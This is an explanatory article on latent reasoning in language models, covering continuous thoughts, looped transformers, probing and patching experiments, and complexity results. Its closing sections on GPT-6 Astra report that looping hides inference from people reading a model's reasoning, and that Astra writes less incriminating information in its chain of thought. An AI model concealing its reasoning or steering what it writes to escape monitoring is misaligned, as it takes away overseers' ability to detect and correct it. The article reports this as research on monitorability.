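Suppose a model is given the rules "A implies B", "A implies C", "B implies D", "C implies E" and "F implies G", and has to decide whether E or G follows from A. If it writes one letter at a time, it first has to choose between B and C. If it chooses B, it reaches D, a dead end, and has to go back.

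Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, prove that a two-layer transformer with continuous thoughts can follow both branches at once. In their construction, each letter has a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others. Thought number *c* is

*z*(*c*) = (1/√|*V*(*c*)|) Σ *u*(*v*),

where *V*(*c*) is the set of letters within *c* steps of the start, |*V*(*c*)| is the number of letters in it, and the sum adds up their vectors *u*(*v*). For the five rules, this gives:

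| Thought | Letters reached | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A | *u*(A) |
| 1 | A, B, C | 0.58 × (*u*(A) + *u*(B) + *u*(C)) |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | 0.45 × (*u*(A) + *u*(B) + *u*(C) + *u*(D) + *u*(E)) |

Each new row takes one forward pass. The first layer copies the premise and conclusion of each rule to a marker at the end of that rule. In the second layer, the latest thought acts as the query and the premises as keys. Multiplying the first thought by *u*(B) gives 0.58 and by *u*(F) gives 0, so the network attends to "B implies D" but not to "F implies G". Attention adds the conclusions D and E to the thought, and the feed-forward network then removes stray small weights and makes the others equal. To answer, the model multiplies the second thought by the vector for each candidate. This gives 0.45 for E and 0 for G, so it answers E.

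The network needs only as many thoughts as the largest distance between connected letters, which is always less than the number of letters, *n*. The best known method with written steps takes about *n*² steps, although Zhu and colleagues have not proved that it needs that many. The network must be wide, because vectors at right angles to each other need a dimension each. The thought is also an explicit record of which letters follow from A, spread over many units like Smolensky's patterns, so a network that worked this way would fit the explicit-model claim.

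### What written and latent thought can each compute

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) extends the comparison from graphs to circuits in general. A written chain can evaluate one gate per token, so its length matches the circuit's size. A continuous thought can hold the outputs of many gates, so the network can evaluate a whole level at a time and the number of thoughts matches the circuit's depth. For example, adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes 1,023 additions but only ten levels. The hidden state must be wide enough to hold all the results, and the proof allows a different network for each input length.

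Xu and Sato prove that this advantage exists for short chains if the classes TC0, TC1, TC2 and so on differ. With about (log *n*)^*k* thoughts, a network can solve exactly the problems in TC*k*, while the same number of written tokens stays within the class below. The proof divides the written chain into groups of log *n* tokens. Li and colleagues had shown that so few tokens add nothing to what a fixed-depth circuit can do, so each group counts as one fixed-depth step. For an input of length one million, 400 written tokens would count as only 20 such steps. The gap closes for longer chains, since with a polynomial number of steps both methods can solve every problem in P.

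Written steps have their own advantage, because the model can choose words at random. This helps with problems such as counting the ways to make "(A and B) or (C and not D)" true. With four letters we can check all 16 combinations and find seven, but with a hundred letters there are too many to check. Random sampling gives a good estimate efficiently, and nobody knows an equally good method without randomness. A model that writes can draw samples in its text, whereas continuous thoughts involve no random choice before the answer. Xu and Sato prove that written steps can solve estimation problems that continuous thoughts can't, provided that some of these problems require randomness. Adding noise to the thoughts, which Shen and colleagues suggest for other reasons, might remove this disadvantage.

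Xu and Sato's experiments used networks that repeat their layers, because these were easier to train than Coconut. Such a network needed six repetitions to combine 64 permutations perfectly, while a written chain of thought needed 32 steps. The results fit the theory but provide little evidence about whether Coconut itself learns to work in parallel.

### Whether trained models search this way

Hao and colleagues inferred parallel search from what Coconut writes when it has to switch to text early. In one ProsQA puzzle, Alex belonged to four categories. After one thought, the model gave "lempus" the highest probability, 0.33. After two, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which follows from a different one of the four, so it had apparently been tracking more than one option.

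Zhu and colleagues found stronger signs in a two-layer network they trained from scratch on similar puzzles. As the network formed its first thought, it paid about 50 times as much attention to rules it could already apply as to the others. Its thoughts also resembled the vectors of reachable categories more than those of other categories. By the fourth thought, its attention had largely narrowed to the correct path. The network was almost always right, while a two-layer network that wrote its steps was right about 75% of the time and one with 12 layers was right 83% of the time. A follow-up, *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), analyses how training produces such mixed thoughts.

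However, the written baselines were weak because their training text contained only the correct path. Mirtaheri and colleagues had found that a network does far better if it learns to write out a full search, including the wrong turns.

The staged training also explains most of Coconut's success on ProsQA. Hao and colleagues trained one model through the same stages with a fixed token in place of each thought, and another with nothing in place of the removed steps. These models scored 96.6% and 95.5%, close to Coconut's 97.0%, although neither fed hidden states back. Feedback made more difference on word problems, where Coconut scored 34.1% and the two variants scored 24.1% and 21.6%.

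Dilgren and Wiegreffe ended the latent phase early in already trained models. On both sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no continuous thoughts. Models that wrote their reasoning needed between 47% and 98% of their steps before the answer settled. To rule out differences in training, Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained models that could each answer immediately, write steps or use continuous thoughts. On the logic puzzles, continuous thoughts changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points compared with immediate answers. On word problems, they added at most 5.9 points and slightly lowered the score in two of four models, while written steps beat them by 3.5 to 29.3 points.

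ProsQA is probably too easy to require feedback. Its shortest solutions average 3.8 steps, and Brinkmann and colleagues' six-layer network could climb as many as five levels of a tree in one pass, so GPT-2's 12 layers should be enough. The two-layer network of Zhu and colleagues can do much less in a single pass. It may rely more on its thoughts, but these removal tests didn't include it.

### Removing and swapping thoughts

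Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, repeated the removal test on GPT-2 with two controls. One uses fixed tokens instead of thoughts, as in Hao and colleagues' variant. The other is a Coconut model that often trained on examples from other stages:

| Model | ProsQA: with thoughts | Without | Word problems: with thoughts | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
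| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Fixed tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

Coconut depends on its thoughts for word problems, but the problems may not require them, since Dilgren and Wiegreffe's three-way models did about as well when they answered immediately. The mixed-stage model improved without its thoughts. Its training had included written steps throughout, so it may have gone back to writing them.

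Aswal and colleagues also ran each model on two problems with different answers and copied hidden states from the first run into the second. If the copied states carry the reasoning, the output should move towards the first answer. On ProsQA, copying the thoughts had almost no effect, while copying the states at the question had a much larger one. On word problems, copying all the thoughts together moved the output of Coconut and CODI more than copying anything else did.

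Thoughts that a model doesn't need can still influence it. Aswal and colleagues identified the directions in each thought to which Coconut's error was most sensitive. Removing the components along these directions left ProsQA accuracy intact, but multiplying them by large factors changed the model's answers far more often than doing the same to random directions. Aswal and colleagues therefore treat influence as a matter of degree. Such strong amplification may push the model into states it never normally reaches, so the test shows only what effect the thoughts could have, which may differ from their usual effect.

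### Whether intermediate results appear in order

Arithmetic with known intermediate results allows a more direct test. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained small CODI models to start with one number, multiply by the next, add 1, keep the remainder after dividing by 50, and repeat. Given 3, 9 and 4, the model should get 28 and then 13.

On two-hop problems like this one, the intermediate result (28) was readable at all six thoughts. Liang and Pan then changed the second number and restored the original hidden states at one position at a time. Restoring the second layer's output at the marker just before the first thought brought back the right answer every time. Restoring the first thought did so in about 80% of cases, and restoring the second in an early layer did so in about 70%. Restoring later thoughts had no effect. Swapping in states from a problem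 with a different intermediate result changed the answer mainly at the same early positions. When they stopped the answer position from attending to the thoughts and the markers around them, accuracy fell to 3.8%.

The network therefore needed the intermediate result but had mostly computed it during its first pass over the question. The thoughts kept that result available until the answer. The last number, 4, went straight from the question to the answer position.

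In problems with three hops, both intermediate results appeared in the thoughts. In problems with four or more hops, only the last one or two did, even with 31 hops. Giving the model up to 20 thoughts or seven layers didn't produce a longer sequence of results.

Liang and Pan attribute this to the information lost at each step. For example, multiplying by 10 and dividing by 50 leaves only five possible remainders, so the result depends little on the earlier steps. Of the multipliers from 1 to 49, only 20 keep all 50 remainders distinct, and the chance that five in a row do so is about 1%. A 31-hop problem can therefore usually be solved from a rough summary of the early steps and the exact values of the last few. When the division is by a prime such as 41, every multiplier keeps all the remainders distinct. Accuracy then dropped sharply, and the intermediate result disappeared from the thoughts.

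The same pattern appeared with lookup tables in place of arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on special properties of primes. The pattern also doesn't prove that the prime problems have to be solved one step at a time. Two consecutive updates amount to a single multiplication and addition, so a network could combine them in pairs, as with shuffled cups, though CODI evidently didn't learn to do this.

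### When a readable result is not a cause

Many continuous thoughts are easy to read. Researchers pass a thought through the part of the network that normally chooses the next word and see which tokens score highest. In one of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's examples, Carmen takes 10 minutes for each of three crosswords and 5 minutes for each of eight sudokus. Coconut's thoughts decode to 30, then 40, then 70, which are the minutes for the crosswords, the sudokus and both together. Across the word problems that the models solved, a complete correct derivation was readable in 65% to 93% of cases, depending on the model, if numbers from the question could fill the gaps. Derivations taken from other problems turned up only 2% to 8% of the time, so chance matches alone don't explain the high rates.

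Dilgren and Wiegreffe then checked derivations without knowing the correct one in advance. They changed a number in the question and tested whether the decoded result changed to match. For Coconut with GPT-2, every step passed at least one of three such checks in 93% of correctly solved problems, and every step passed all three in 67%. Derivations were much harder to find when the answer was wrong. These checks show that a thought responds to the right numbers in the question, but they don't show that the answer depends on the thought. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe their evidence as correlational.

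In the controls of Aswal and colleagues, the model with fixed tokens displayed correct intermediate results more often than CODI, although it had no feedback and solved far fewer word problems. It also reproduced the apparent parallel search on ProsQA. The mixed-stage model, which did have feedback, showed the opposite pattern and put less probability on the right categories after more thoughts. Training on worked solutions may leave traces of the steps at these positions whether or not the model uses them there.

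The intermediate results decoded from CODI's thoughts don't account for its accuracy on their own. When Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write only those results, it solved 34.0% of the word problems, nearly ten percentage points less than CODI.

### Scale by late 2026

Most of these experiments used six thoughts and either GPT-2 or a model with about 1 billion parameters. Hao and colleagues also trained Coconut on two larger Llama models. With 3 billion parameters, accuracy on word problems rose from 26.0% when the model answered immediately to 31.7% with Coconut. The gain was smaller with 8 billion parameters, from 42.2% to 43.6%.

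Research has spread well beyond these models. The survey *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers work on hidden states for reasoning, perception, memory, robot control and communication between AI systems. But leading commercial models still write their reasoning as text. Pachocki has said that OpenAI's frontier models are within a factor of two of GPT-4 in depth. That would be hard to reconcile with long chains of continuous thoughts, because each thought adds another pass through the network.

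Hao and colleagues suspect that larger models gain less because their extensive language training makes the switch to continuous thoughts harder. They expect that networks will have to learn to compute in hidden states from the start of training to match written reasoning in general.

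## Running the same layers repeatedly

A looped transformer runs a block of layers, feeds the output back into the same block, and repeats this several times before it produces a token. This adds no positions to the sequence, whereas a model that reasons with continuous thoughts adds one for each thought and runs its whole stack of layers each time. OpenAI reportedly uses looping in GPT-6 Astra, which would bring it closer to everyday use than any other way of feeding hidden states back.

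### One block, applied many times

In slightly different notation, *Looped Transformers* writes the basic design as a recurrence:

*h*(0) = *P*(*x*),

*h*(*r* + 1) = *F*(*h*(*r*)) for *r* = 0, …, *R* − 1,

*y* = *G*(*h*(*R*)).

*P* turns the input *x* into the initial hidden states, *F* is the shared block, *R* is the number of loops, and *G* turns the final hidden states into a prediction. The state *h* normally contains one vector for every token, and each loop updates all of them. Many designs also give *F* the input in every loop so that *h* doesn't lose information about it.

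Suppose the block can apply one rule each time it runs. Given A and the rules "A implies B", "B implies C" and "C implies D", the first loop adds B, the second C and the third D. An ordinary network needs separate weights for each step and stops after its last layer. A looped network could apply a chain of a thousand rules by running its block a thousand times, if training has produced a block that leaves each result in a form the next loop can use.

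Looping saves parameters but not computation, because a block of four layers that runs eight times needs as much computation as 32 separate layers. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained both versions in *Inside the Loop*. Training took about 329 minutes for each, although the looped network had 3.2 million parameters and the ordinary one had 25.7 million.

Biran and colleagues copied hidden states back to earlier layers by hand. Looping could also do this automatically, since each loop sends the hidden states back through the layers that store facts.

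### How training handles the number of loops

If a network always trains with four loops, nothing in its training ensures that it will work with three or five. Geiping and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters, by choosing the number of loops at random for each training step, with an average of 32. They applied the loss only to the final prediction and backpropagated through at most the last eight loops, which reduces the computation needed for training.

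The Ouro models instead learn to predict the next token after every loop. They also learn a probability of stopping at each loop, and this probability determines how much that loop's prediction counts in training. They can stop early on easy tokens.

How much a further loop appears to help depends partly on such choices. *Looped Transformers* describes an experiment by Bae and colleagues, who converted a Gemma model to run its layers twice and varied how much the first loop's prediction counted in training:

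| Weight of the first prediction | Accuracy after one loop | After two loops | Gain from the second loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 42.1% | 52.4% | 10.3 points |
| 0.05 | 46.0% | 52.6% | 6.6 points |
| 0.30 | 48.5% | 52.2% | 3.7 points |

The result after two loops barely changed. The gain varied mostly because of how well the model had learned to answer after one loop, so a steep improvement with added loops doesn't by itself show that the problems needed them.

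### Gains in language models

Huginn repeats a block of four layers, with a few ordinary layers before and after it. Its scores rise as it runs more loops and level off sooner on simple questions than on mathematics. But *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Lu and colleagues later analyzed the model and found only marginal gains from added loops.

In a more controlled comparison, Saunshi and colleagues (2025) trained one model that runs 12 layers twice and another with 24 separate layers, both on 250 billion tokens. The looped model averaged 34.3 on mathematical word problems, compared with 29.3 for the ordinary one. But it was worse at predicting text in general, with a perplexity of 7.90 against 7.40 (lower is better). The ordinary model's layers had about twice as many weights for storing knowledge, which may matter more for predicting text than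 for working through a calculation.

The Ouro models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, run up to four loops and were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. Their developers report that the models match ordinary models of up to 12 billion parameters on many tests, although differences in training data could explain some of this. *Looped Transformers* reports that the larger model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems later rose from 71.6% to 86.0% when training applied the reward for a correct answer to the predictions at every loop instead of only the last. This version of Ouro also writes out its reasoning, so the loops supplement written reasoning instead of replacing it.

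### Small networks that solve puzzles

Some of the most striking results come from networks that can't write at all. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has 27 million parameters in two modules, a fast one that updates several times for each update of the slow one. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaces both with a single network of 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises a hidden state and its current answer. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, compare them with their own design, QRR, partly by rerunning the older models:

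| Model | Parameters | Hard Sudoku | 30 × 30 mazes | Mini-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 55.4% | 74.5% | 56.4% |
| TRM | 7 million | 75.7% | 85.3% | 40.9% |
| QRR | 7 million | 97.9% | 85.8% | 62.4% |

The networks learned Sudoku from 1,000 puzzles and 1,000 altered versions of each. Their skill at one kind of puzzle doesn't transfer to others the way a language model's abilities can. Still, these small networks find Sudoku solutions, which depend on many constraints at once, without writing down any intermediate steps.

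HRM became known in 2025 for its score on ARC-AGI-1, a test of inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. It solved 32% of the hidden puzzles when the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, examined where the score came from. When the foundation replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score came within about five percentage points, so the hierarchy contributed little. The outer loop, in which the whole model revises its answer, mattered more, since a single revision raised the score by about 13 points. Much of the performance also depended on training with the worked examples that accompany the test puzzles.

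TRM's results mostly agree with this analysis. TRM has no hierarchy and still beats HRM on Sudoku and mazes, but it does worse on Mini-ARC, a smaller relative of ARC-AGI.

### Whether each loop makes one inference

Sesodia and colleagues chose a task in which every intermediate result is known. The network receives, in random order, the arrows that link 16 points in a cycle, then must output the point a given number of hops from a starting point. The longest problems take eight hops, because beyond that, going backwards is shorter.

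A network that ran four layers eight times learned the task in all five training runs, while an ordinary network with 32 separate layers failed in all five. However, both used a learning rate that favoured the looped network. At a lower learning rate, the ordinary network succeeded in four of five runs and the looped network again succeeded in all five. Looping therefore made the task easier to learn, although the ordinary network could also represent a solution.

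Using probes, the researchers found that the looped network's state went through the points on the path in order, a few layers apart. When the ordinary network worked on a four-hop problem, no point after the start was readable in the first 25 layers, and then all the later points became readable between layers 26 and 30.

The speed depended on how many loops the network had for an eight-hop problem:

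| Network | Progress along the path |
|---|---|
| 2 layers, 16 loops | About one hop per loop in two of three runs, finishing by loop 12 |
| 4 layers, 8 loops | Two loops for the first hop, then roughly one hop per loop, with two in a single loop later |
| 8 layers, 4 loops | Several hops per loop, finishing in the fourth |

These networks therefore learned to take one hop per loop when they had time for it, but repetition alone doesn't force them to. In the third run with 16 loops, the network gave the right answer by loop 10 although most of the intermediate points never became readable, so it may have used another method.

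Sesodia and colleagues tested whether the network used its state by copying in the hidden states near the answer from a run with a different starting point. In two of three networks, copying after the second loop or later always produced the answer for the other starting point. In the third, this happened only from the sixth loop onward.

A harder test used a state copied from a problem with a different cycle. If the state recorded only the current point, the network should have continued from that point along the arrows of the new cycle. Only one of five networks did so. In the other four, the state probably also contained information specific to the cycle it came from.

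### The same weights can do different work

Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, found less regular progress on a similar task. They trained a two-layer block to follow eight hops in either eight or six loops. In the eight-loop network, some walks advanced mainly one point per loop and others mainly two. In the six-loop network, the speed varied within a single walk.

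The block's weights never change, so the difference must come from the state that enters it. Wu and colleagues tested this by inserting a small trained layer just before an additional loop. This layer transforms each token's vector separately and can't look up arrows. With one version of the layer, the next loop advanced exactly one point in 99.6% of cases, and with another it advanced two points in 98.2%. The block had evidently learned both operations, and the state determined which one it performed.

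They then applied the method to the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro. The model read sentences in which people pass a letter to one another and had to say who held it after eight transfers, though its extra training had covered only problems with up to four. It solved none of 256 problems without the inserted layer and 251 with the layer inserted before loops two, three and four. Copying only the attention patterns of 16 selected heads from the successful runs into the unsuccessful ones gave 248 correct answers. Ouro could therefore follow eight transfers in four loops but didn't direct its attention to the right sentences on its own.

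These results recall Hinton's idea of rational inference, since the same connections do different work depending on what the units currently hold.

### Fixed points and repeating cycles

Outside such artificial tasks, many looped language models soon stop making progress. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four of them for 128 loops on 256 school word problems. In three (Huginn, a Llama model converted to loop, and a smaller model called Parcae), the state quickly approached a fixed point, where another loop doesn't change it. The state of the fourth, Ouro, kept drifting.

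At a fixed point, each layer in the block still changes the state, but by the end of the block the state is back where it began. Each layer has its own fixed point, so the state goes through the same cycle in every loop. Once the cycle repeats exactly, further loops can't add an inference, because the block receives the same input and must produce the same output.

Blayney and colleagues also found that a loop often resembles a full pass through an ordinary model, in which attention spreads information between positions in some layers and later layers refine the prediction of the next token. Ouro goes through much the same stages in each loop as Llama models do in a single pass. This looks more like going over the problem again than moving on to the next line of a proof. However, the measurements describe broad patterns of attention and would miss a chain of inferences within those patterns.

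Differences in training may explain the contrast with the orderly paths that Sesodia and colleagues found. Their networks always had the same number of loops and were trained on problems of every length, each with a correct intermediate point. Huginn was trained on general text with a varying number of loops. Sesodia and colleagues don't claim that a sequence of readable steps would form under those conditions. They also point out that Lu and colleagues, who found little evidence of such steps in Huginn, relied on the model's own output layers and trained no probes.

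Supplying a copy of the input in every loop makes fixed points much more likely. Blayney and colleagues found that the state of untrained networks became stable under most designs with this copy and under none without it. The networks of Rumelhart and colleagues similarly settle while the input keeps some of their units at constant values.

### When reasoning ends before the loops do

A network can use settling as a signal to stop. Park and Rusch examine an earlier puzzle solver, the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM), which halts when its state has almost stopped changing. This signal often comes late, because the state can keep moving after the answer is correct and stable. Near a solution, FPRM's state tends to flip from one side of its resting point to the other, while HRM's spirals towards it.

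To test whether the oscillation causes the delay, Park and Rusch removed it once from a state close to the solution and let the network continue as usual. The state settled sooner and the answer stayed the same. Suppressing the oscillation before the answer was stable made FPRM less accurate, so oscillation can be part of the computation early on and then needlessly delay settling once the answer is stable.

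QRR gets around this by ignoring one kind of motion. It represents each token with pairs of numbers that can rotate together without affecting the prediction, and it halts when nothing but this rotation is left. The next table shows how the two networks did when they chose their own stopping point:

| Puzzle | Model | Halted within the limit | Typical number of steps | Correct when halted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
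| Hard Sudoku | FPRM | 100% | 122 | 91.1% |
| Hard Sudoku | QRR | 98.0% | 27 | 99.9% |
| Mazes with one solution | FPRM | 96.4% | 36 | 98.2% |
| Mazes with one solution | QRR | 98.0% | 42 | 98.5% |

FPRM reached a stable state on every Sudoku but gave a wrong answer to almost one in eleven. A network can therefore stop changing without having reached a valid conclusion, just as the Necker cube network can settle on either reading of the drawing. Hard puzzles also took far longer than typical ones, with 5% of Sudokus needing more than 3,700 steps in FPRM and more than 860 in QRR, so any fixed number of loops would waste time on the easy puzzles or cut off the hard ones.

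### Problems longer than those in training

A harder Sudoku still has 81 cells. A more demanding test is to give a network longer problems than it was trained on and see whether it can solve them by running more loops, as a person would apply the same method for longer.

Huginn can run 64 loops, twice its training average. *Looped Transformers* warns against reading such results as extrapolation, because a model trained with varying numbers of loops may already have run that many during training. Blayney and colleagues provide preliminary evidence that stable models behave predictably beyond the trained number of loops, while unstable ones fail. But a stable model may just be keeping the same answer. Solving a longer chain requires the state to keep changing until the chain ends and to settle only then.

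Wu and colleagues observed both behaviours. In the examples they plotted, the network reached the right point and stayed there for up to 16 loops. But the network they used for steering moved on to the next point 48.2% of the time when it ran one extra loop without the inserted layer. When they used the inserted layer repeatedly to push the walk further, accuracy fell quickly. With the one-hop version, it was 93.6% after two extra loops and 56.3% after three. With a mixture of one-hop and two-hop versions, it was 10.1% after eight loops. Small errors in the state apparently build up, as mistakes do in a long written chain. Writing out the steps has an advantage, because choosing a token removes small deviations from the state.

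Extra loops can give better results when training prepares the network for them. Wu and colleagues cite Fan and colleagues (2025), whose looped transformers handled longer inputs than those in training. The tasks had a known iterative solution, and the number of loops grew with the size of the problem. Sesodia and colleagues did not test extra loops, but their experiment with a larger cycle suggests that long chains are hard to learn. On a cycle of 32 points, where going backwards no longer shortens the path, the looped network learned the first six hops in one run and at most one hop in the other two. The ordinary 32-layer network never learned more than one.

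### What the state can remember

More loops give a network more time but no more memory. Zhang works out when this matters by counting the bits that survive from one step to the next:

| Method | Memory carried forward |
|---|---|
| Loop with a small state of *s* vectors | *s* × *d* × *p* bits |
| Loop with one vector for each of *n* tokens | *n* × *d* × *p* bits |
| Written text of *ℓ* tokens | *ℓ* × log *V* bits |

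Here *d* is the number of entries in a vector, *p* the number of bits per entry and *V* the size of the vocabulary.

For a loop with a small state, Zhang proves that an ordinary computer could simulate *T* loops using memory at most proportional to *sdp* + log *n* + log *T*. The computer stores the state and a counter, and it rereads the input whenever the network attends to it. If the state grows only polylogarithmically with the input, the computation needs only polylogarithmic memory, even for a very large number of loops. Theorists believe that some problems in P need more memory than that. If they are right, such a loop can't draw every conclusion that follows from rules with several premises, but a model that writes enough text can.

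For example, the list of proved letters takes 1,000 bits if there are 1,000 letters. A state of 32 numbers at 16 bits each has only 512 bits, so it can't hold every possible list. The network could erase a letter and prove it again later, but for the hardest sets of rules, no known way of doing this works with so little memory.

Zhang also trained small loops to follow several chains of pointers at once. When the state had fewer vectors than there were chains, average accuracy was about 4%. A loop with one vector per input position was almost always right. These results support the theorem less than they appear to, because a single vector had ample bits to record several positions among 16. The small networks seem to have failed to learn to store several positions in one vector. Some networks with enough vectors also failed, depending on how training started.

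Most looped language models avoid this limit by keeping a vector for every token. With the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2, one such vector has as many bits as about 770 written tokens, so the state for a 1,000-token question could in principle hold as much as 770,000 tokens of text. But that state stays the same size as the model loops unless its designers add positions, whereas written reasoning can keep growing. To prove that *m* loops can reproduce *m* written steps, Saunshi and colleagues add *m* positions, widen the vectors and use more attention heads.

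### What is known about deployed models

Some openly available models, including Nanbeige 4.2, repeat their layers. The evidence for the leading commercial models is mostly indirect because their designs are secret. In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, another name for looping, in part of Astra. OpenAI researchers responded that they had limited its use so that people could still follow the model's reasoning (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …*). OpenAI has not published how many loops Astra uses or which layers it repeats.

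*How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes Pachocki's limit of twice GPT-4's depth. A looped model can stay within this limit, since running 32 layers twice gives the same depth as running 64 layers once. But a model that loops dozens of times through a large block for every token would exceed it.

Depth could still increase considerably within that limit. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI's previous models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If one of them was two-thirds as deep as GPT-4, an Astra nearly twice as deep as GPT-4 would be almost three times as deep as that earlier model. Redwood Research considers a twofold or threefold increase possible but does not claim that it happened. At the historical rate, depth doubles only every three to four years.

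Astra's abilities are consistent with greater depth. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how long people need for tasks that the model gets right half the time without written reasoning. The estimate for Astra is roughly 15 to 40 minutes, while an earlier forecast had expected the best models to pass seven minutes by 2028. Astra improved clearly on tasks with dependent steps, such as lookups with several hops. Better training or wider layers could also produce these gains, and the estimate is imprecise because Astra solved nearly all the tasks in the test.

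Looping lets a model do more of its inference between one word and the next, where people who read its reasoning can't see it. Sebastian Raschka points out that looping doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning, and that a larger ordinary model may also need to write less. But loops are easier to add than layers because they need no new weights. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the method and taking it further.

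Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor. OpenAI found that Astra can control what it writes in its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol could, and is less likely to write down incriminating information. Redwood Research says the cause is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with a deeper design being an important contributor. Pachocki attributes the general decline in monitorability to reasons that don't depend on the architecture. Choosing between these explanations would require comparing otherwise similar models with and without loops, and OpenAI has published no such comparison.
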